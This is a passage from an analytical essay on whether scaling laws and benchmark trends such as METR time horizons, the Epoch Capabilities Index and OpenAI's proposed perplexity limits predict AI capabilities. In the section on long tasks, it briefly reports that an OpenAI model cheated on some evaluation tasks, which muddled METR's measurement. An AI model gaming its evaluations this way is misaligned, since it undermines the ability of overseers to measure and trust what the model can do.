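where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14 percent. If k is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it to 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises to 61 percent.

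A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and very low rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

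OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, but they covered only problems that much smaller models could occasionally solve. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size, data and compute secret, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the predictions.

### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models score no better than chance. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

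One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 operations. On MMLU, the set of exam questions that DeepMind used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, models trained with about 10^22 operations scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

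Flat performance across model sizes can also mislead people about why models fail. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed at Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes OpenAI had proposed.

Wei and colleagues describe these jumps as phase transitions. GPT-3 and LaMDA have different thresholds, which is compatible with that description because critical temperatures also vary between materials. But physicists classify continuous transitions by their exponents, and these plots have too few models near each jump to measure an exponent.

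Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps come from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". For example, suppose a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is x^(−1/3), where x is some measure of scale. The probability of producing that token is e^(−loss). If the answer has ten tokens and the test gives no partial credit, the model has to get all ten right.

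| Scale x | Loss per token | Probability of each token | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 63% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 81% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 63% |

On a test with 100 questions, the two smallest models would perform almost equally badly, although one is far better than the other at predicting each token. The loss does not change suddenly at any scale.

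This also helps explain OpenAI's success with HumanEval. The negative logarithm of the last column is 10·x^(−1/3), the same form as OpenAI's formula. Taking logarithms undoes the distortion, but only with enough attempts to measure the low pass rates. The smallest model in the table would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right, and that they could not predict from a smoothly falling loss at what scale the score would start to rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

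### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best-known evidence for genuine jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the tests, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

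Those four tests were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems, and a Chinese translation of the same problems. The shared threshold is striking, but the tests form two closely related pairs, so it is more like two matching results than four. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the tokenizer divides it, so other developers couldn't use it as a constant.

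Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, began to improve earlier. They did not count this as progress on the task, which seems right. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

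So some jumps remain even when the metric changes. Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies as the reason these scores are hard to predict. Suppose a model's probability of answering with the correct letter rises from 1 to 10 percent, and so does its probability of answering with each of the three wrong letters. The loss on the correct answer falls a lot, but the model has learned only to answer with a letter, so any score that compares the options with one another stays at chance.

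The two sides therefore disagree partly about what should count as progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in internal representations during single training runs. Someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is 90 percent correct, so a smooth metric helps with forecasting only if it can be reliably converted into the score that person cares about.

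### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some trends are more misleading than a flat line because they point in the wrong direction. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won.

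Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that scores on some of the prize tasks recovered in still larger models, producing a U-shaped curve. OpenAI found the same with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. One plausible explanation is that small models guess, medium-sized models learn the shortcut of judging a bet by its result, and large models learn to judge it by the odds. A researcher who tested only small and medium-sized models would see scores fall steadily and could not know that the decline would end.

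### Eighteen predictable tasks out of 46

These could be rare exceptions. To find out how common they are, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had proposed a simple relation between loss and performance and tested it with well-known training texts and tasks.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how scores changed with validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training). They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, were predictable. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too noisily, showed no trend or improved in a sudden jump.

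The choice of validation text also mattered. Comparing the losses of models trained on different texts requires a common validation text, and there is no obvious best choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of an everyday scene, and CoQA tests whether it can answer conversational questions about a passage. The table shows which training text appeared to give better scores at the same validation loss.

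| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on computer code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA | RedPajama | C4 |

Both columns use the same models and scores, and differ only in the text used to measure the loss. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. Models trained on RedPajama would then reach a low loss on code while still fairly weak at other things, so their scores would look low for their loss.

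Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, and found clearly different trends on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's, where the questions had more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's data, but only because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

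The BoolQ result is a reason for caution about the 39 percent figure, since some tasks without a visible trend might show one over a wider range. Sorting curves by shape also involves some judgement. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share unknown biases, and that their results show downstream scaling laws to be unreliable only "under current practice", which better methods might improve. The figure describes these 46 tasks in one experimental setting, so it is not the probability that a new test will be predictable, but it does show that irregular scaling is too common to treat as an exception.

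### Equal loss and equal ability

There is a more encouraging result for developers who keep their training data fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 saved checkpoints to study how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The relation usually followed a shifted power law,

L_task = E_task + K·(L_text − E_text)^κ

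where the two E terms are the lowest losses achievable with that training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one factor at a time to see whether the curve moved. Model size, the length of text the model could read at once and the optimiser settings made almost no difference. The tokenizer and the architecture made a small one. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially.

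Some of their results appear below, for models with about 420 million parameters trained on about 8 billion tokens. Mamba, unlike Llama, does not use attention. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of many sources.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
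| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same average loss on general text as those trained on C4, but their losses on correct answers differ by 0.74. Switching from Llama to Mamba changes the loss on correct answers by at most 0.16. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do worse on the test questions than the FineWeb-Edu models.

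The correspondence between loss and ability therefore applies only to models trained on the same data, because loss is an average. Suppose half of a validation text is encyclopaedia articles and half is code. A model with losses of 2.0 on the articles and 1.0 on the code has the same average as a model with 1.4 and 1.6, but the two would do well on different tests. Models that learn from the same data seem to improve on its parts in much the same order, so those with equal averages also tend to have similar strengths. Models trained on different data can have equal averages but different strengths. The reversals between C4 and RedPajama involve models trained on different data, so they do not contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

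But models with equal losses can have equal scores even when nobody can predict those scores. Du and colleagues' models of every size lay on one curve, yet the curve bent sharply at a loss of 2.2. A developer can use this correspondence to compare two architectures by their losses without running every test, but it doesn't give the score at a loss that no model has yet reached.

"Ability" also has a narrow meaning here. Mamba never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as closely as it did on other tasks. Predicting a score from that loss also requires knowing how much probability the model assigns to the wrong options.

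The result also does not cover later training with human feedback or rewards, because the models had only conventional next-token training. Some public models that use the same weights for their first and last layers did not fit the expected curve, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test whether the shared weights were the reason. They also cite a study in which growing a network deeper during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy. Lourie and colleagues still found the evidence strong enough to adopt the correspondence as a working assumption in their 2026 study of small models.

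Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that an average loss hides useful information. They trained neural networks to forecast the rest of a model's scores from the first 20 percent of its training run. One network used only the past scores, and another also used the average probability that the model gave to the correct tokens. The network without the average was more accurate on eight of ten groups of test questions. A third network, which used the probabilities of individual tokens, was the best of the three on all ten.

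### Power laws with breaks

If a single power law cannot describe sudden gains or U-shaped curves, a more flexible formula might. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws smoothly together. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where y is the error or score, x is the scale, and a is the limit that y approaches. Far below the break at x = d, the last bracket is close to 1, and y − a falls with exponent c₀. Far above it, y − a falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket with its own c, d and f. A negative c can make the curve turn around, so the formula can also describe double descent.

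Caballero and colleagues compared their formula's extrapolations with those of four simpler formulas. Theirs was the most accurate on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks, while the next best formula was the most accurate on 10. It was also the most accurate on 15 of 20 language tasks, though ten of the 20 concerned ordinary loss. Of the ten downstream language tasks, it was the most accurate on seven, and on one of the other three its error was about seven times that of the best formula.

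*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, the 2026 successor, lets model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate vary at once. Besides the product of power laws, its formula has separate terms for the limits that each quantity imposes and for the harm from overfitting or a bad learning rate. The formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks.

### Flexibility and extrapolation

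A formula that could fit any result gains little support from fitting the one that occurred. A power law plus a constant excludes curves that switch between rising and falling, but Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. They also think it fairly likely that formulas of this kind are the "true" form of scaling for many or perhaps all neural networks. Without a limit on the number of breaks, no smooth curve could refute that claim.

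The number of constants is also a practical problem, since a formula with one break has six. In one set of tests, Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to seven GPT-3 models and predicted the score of an eighth that was more than ten times larger. The predictions they show are accurate, but they chose tasks with little noise and explain that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven data points.

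Testing on held-out points is the right response to this objection, because flexible formulas often fit well and predict badly. These results are therefore evidence that many scaling curves consist of a few smooth segments. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* also compares the full formula with three simpler versions that can approximate the same curves if they have enough breaks. The full formula usually extrapolated better, so its advantage must come from its structure rather than greater flexibility.

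However, these tests cannot show that the formula predicts breaks before they are detectable in the data. For a sharp break with f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, y − a is only 0.01 percent below the original power law at half the scale of the break, a difference no realistic experiment would detect. At twice the scale of the break, it is 50 percent below.

Caballero and colleagues found this limit when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each point was the average of more than 1,000 runs. In a simulation with no noise, they still needed data up to 415 examples. The 2026 formula also needs fitted points close enough to each break.

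The broken law also did less well when other researchers tested it. Hu and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, fitted the law to each of their tasks and compared it with a simple S-shaped curve. They gave both formulas the true future loss, so only the conversion from loss to score was being tested. The broken law had lower average error on four of the ten groups of questions and higher error on the other six. Both formulas had about four times as much error on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar models. The unfamiliar models differed in data, size and architecture, so the test does not show which difference caused the larger error. But we would expect a larger error if the formulas' constants are specific to a training set.

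Physicists' corrections to scaling also add terms to a power law, but the exponents come from theory and have to hold for every material in a universality class. In a broken scaling law, each task has its own exponents and breaks, which researchers can so far find only by fitting.

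## Capability trends used in forecasts

Forecasters often predict AI progress by plotting the best models' test results against release dates and extending the line, without using loss or compute. These lines can look remarkably straight because combining many tasks into one number smooths out much of the irregularity of individual tasks. Two well-known examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

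### METR's time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. A model attempts each task six times, and METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

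P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and s sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when t = h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If h is 2 hours and s is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over tasks that vary a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

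### Seven months or four

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a specific date.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* gives 3.5 months for the recent trend, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update.

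The difference matters a lot to forecasts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Reaching 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, would take just over five doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 5 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 35 months |
| 6.1 months | ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 31 months |
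| 4.4 months | ryan_greenblatt, 2025 | 22 months |
| 4 months | Round figure for the recent pace | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 18 months |

With a seven-month doubling time, a model would reach 167 hours around October 2028. With four months, it would do so around July 2027.

Forecasters have already underestimated how quickly capabilities grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. By November, according to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that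 take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result matched Cotra's 80th percentile.

The doubling time is nevertheless more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis including the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. That would leave the doubling time unchanged but shift the date of a forecast by about five months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

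### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if its task suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January but had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein warning about how noisy this estimate is. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next and much stronger model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

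METR could not give a firm figure for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The highest and lowest estimates are more than four doublings apart, which is over two years of progress at the trend's rate of one doubling every seven months.

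METR replaced its chart in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid trend therefore continued on tasks with checkable answers, but the update gives less reason to expect the same time horizon in open-ended research. It is also harder to join the old and new parts of the trend line, because METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of the longest new tasks.

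### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single suite eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks, old and new, on one scale. Ho and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). It comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have taken different tests. As Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains, the formula is

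score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Epoch AI estimates all the constants together from the whole table of scores.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 27 percent, which puts its capability 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88 percent, which puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. We can't compare the two models until a third model takes both benchmarks. If it scores 88 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one, the hard benchmark must be 3 units more difficult, so the new model is 6 units above the old one.

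The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The links between benchmarks are also fairly weak, because most of the roughly 200 models Lewis counts have been tested on only a minority of the roughly 50 benchmarks. The interval for the first version of GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, nearly as wide as the gap between the two reference models.

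### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The candidates include a straight line, a line with a bend, several smooth curves that steepen, and a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

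On three of the four measures, curves with acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The best predictions overall came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would have been hard to detect.

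Testing on later data does not remove hindsight completely, because nobody could have proposed separate lines for reasoning models before such models existed. Several curves that steepen in other ways also did well, so the acceleration is better established than its form. The form matters for forecasts because two straight lines predict steady progress at the new rate, while a hyperbola predicts infinite capability on a particular date.

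In a separate analysis that allowed one change of slope, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024 and METR's horizon 40 percent faster in October 2024. A 40 percent increase would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, a more cautious estimate than 3.5 or 3.6. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI, so either the break date is imprecise or reasoning models were not the whole cause.

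### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Its models' scores had followed a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, scored far above it. To express the change as a ratio of slopes, Anthropic had to decide where the old line ended.

| Break placed at | Slope before, points per year | Slope after, points per year | Ratio |
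|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows use the same data. With the later break, the new slope depends almost entirely on the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. They came out two months apart, so an error of one point in that difference changes the slope by six points per year. In Epoch AI's public index, the intervals for leading models often extend three points or more above and below the estimate. An error of three points would change the slope by 18 points per year, which is more than the earlier slope itself.

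The slope depends on the announcement date as much as on the score. A slope of 67.4 points per year over two months is a rise of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced the same model three months later, with no other model in between, the slope would have been 27 and the ratio 1.7.

The result was good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, because only a very large measurement error could account for its distance from the old line. But without results from later models, one point cannot distinguish a lasting increase in the rate of progress from a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. In the year after Opus 4.6, the steeper line would give a rise of 67 points, while a jump followed by the old slope would give only about 24.

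Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line. The gain had therefore not reached all of Anthropic's models, but the frontier had not necessarily slowed down, because the frontier trend counts only the best model available at the time. The announcement date also did not determine the score, since two models announced so close together by the same company scored very differently.

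A longer record suggests that the speedup was real but closer to the smaller ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, which includes 1.86 but not 4.28. However, outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

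### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Lewis objects to the vertical axis of all these charts. To tell whether AI progress is speeding up, we need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which each step represents the same amount of the thing measured. Benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. If so, changing the spacing of the axis can turn a steepening curve into a straight line or the reverse.

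Measuring capability in minutes does not avoid the problem. METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between those two models would be larger than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis thinks the logarithm is closer to what people mean by capability, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, but METR's data does not prove that this scale is the right one.

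The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the logistic formula, but Ho and colleagues found that a clipped straight line fitted the benchmark scores about equally well. Lewis concedes that changing the formula would hardly affect the broad picture, and is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models are good at. The index is supposed to correct for sharper benchmarks, but the correction depends on every benchmark following the same logistic shape.

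METR's suite may have a similar flaw, because it combines short tasks that require a single action with longer ones that require many. As with ten-token answers that get no partial credit, a small improvement on each action becomes a large one on the whole task. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models reach the longer tasks, and METR's trend does steepen near the point where the suite changes from one kind to the other. Lewis suggests that the ECI and the time horizon might both show an acceleration in 2024 because they share this flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration. Both Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's predict this, so the result doesn't favor either one, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

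Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion by letting the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while horizons were short, but it cannot explain the rapid growth since August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was already over two hours.

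Forecasters can accept much of this criticism and still predict when a measure will reach some value. Predicting when a model will complete half of METR's month-long tasks requires the measured trend to continue, but not that the step from one hour to two equal the step from two hours to four. METR also warns against treating the horizon as a measure of general ability. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The criticism still applies to claims about speed, such as the estimate that Anthropic's progress doubled, because they depend on equal steps. Lewis notes that Epoch AI treats changes in the ECI's slope as real changes in the speed of progress.

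Forecasting performance on ordinary work also requires relating the measured tasks to that work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own research. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, which would be a more serious problem, but four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

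*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a smaller test at Epoch AI. None of the six models tested, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of Epoch's employees on real work tasks. The ECI may still rank the models correctly, but this result makes it hard to say what score a model would need to replace an employee.

### What moves the line

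Even if capability were measured perfectly, plotting it against dates would be a problem because dates do not cause progress. Developers improve models by using more training compute and by finding better algorithms. Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, the amount of compute the old algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance.

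Suppose that reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power −0.1, close to the exponent that Porian and colleagues found. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the reducible loss halves every 2.8 years. If investors then stop paying for larger training runs, effective compute grows only threefold a year and halving the loss takes 6.3 years. The trend over time has slowed by more than half, but the scaling law has not changed. Moore's law similarly depended on companies' investment.

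A change in how developers divide their compute can also change the trend. The acceleration of 2024 came as they used much more compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the fast pace may not last once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total compute. A company can increase its reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold without buying more chips by raising that share from 1 percent to 50 percent, but after that, it can grow only about as fast as compute overall.

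AI may now be having the opposite effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of Anthropic's overall pace would require if AI's help with research were the only cause. If compute and algorithms each contributed one unit to the old pace, the doubled pace is four units. Compute still supplies one, so algorithmic progress must triple to supply the other three. If research output grows as the square root of labour and of compute for experiments, tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour.

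These assumptions are rough, and Cotra's own range for the increase in labour is fourfold to ninefold. But that increase is only enough to start the faster trend. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. Cotra guesses that AI now has to multiply researchers' work about tenfold, and that this multiple must keep rising to sustain the faster trend.

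## Scaling regularities in safety arguments and AI policy

When a developer or a government uses a regularity to decide whether a model is safe to train or release, mistakes are harder to undo than in a forecast, which can be revised, as Cotra did with hers. The regularity is also less likely to hold, because a limit based on it gives developers a reason to find ways of meeting the limit without giving up capability. New models can differ in kind from the ones used to fit the regularity, as reasoning models did in 2024. Safety can also depend on the single worst response among millions, which an average such as the loss predicts poorly.

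### A limit on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use these figures to compare models and set shared safety standards. The proposed measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the loss per token, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.

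Under the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose an inspector, a penalty or a value for the first limit.

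The table combines OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the abilities reported for each level in 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
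| Below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet observed |

The proposal assumes that a given loss will correspond to roughly the same level of ability, and of danger, in future models. Pachocki reasons that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out intelligence that pretraining has already produced. If so, the loss limits how much later training can achieve.

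The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing the models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The last row is a prediction, but it doesn't name an ability, so almost any impressive result could seem to confirm it.

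Nobody knows the irreducible loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose the reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power −1/6, the exponent Liu and Gore propose. The table shows how much more effective compute two of OpenAI's steps would then take, using two made-up values for the irreducible loss.

| Fall in log-perplexity | Floor at 0.30 | Floor at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 5 times | 53 times |
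| 0.76 to 0.69 | 2.7 times | 32 times |

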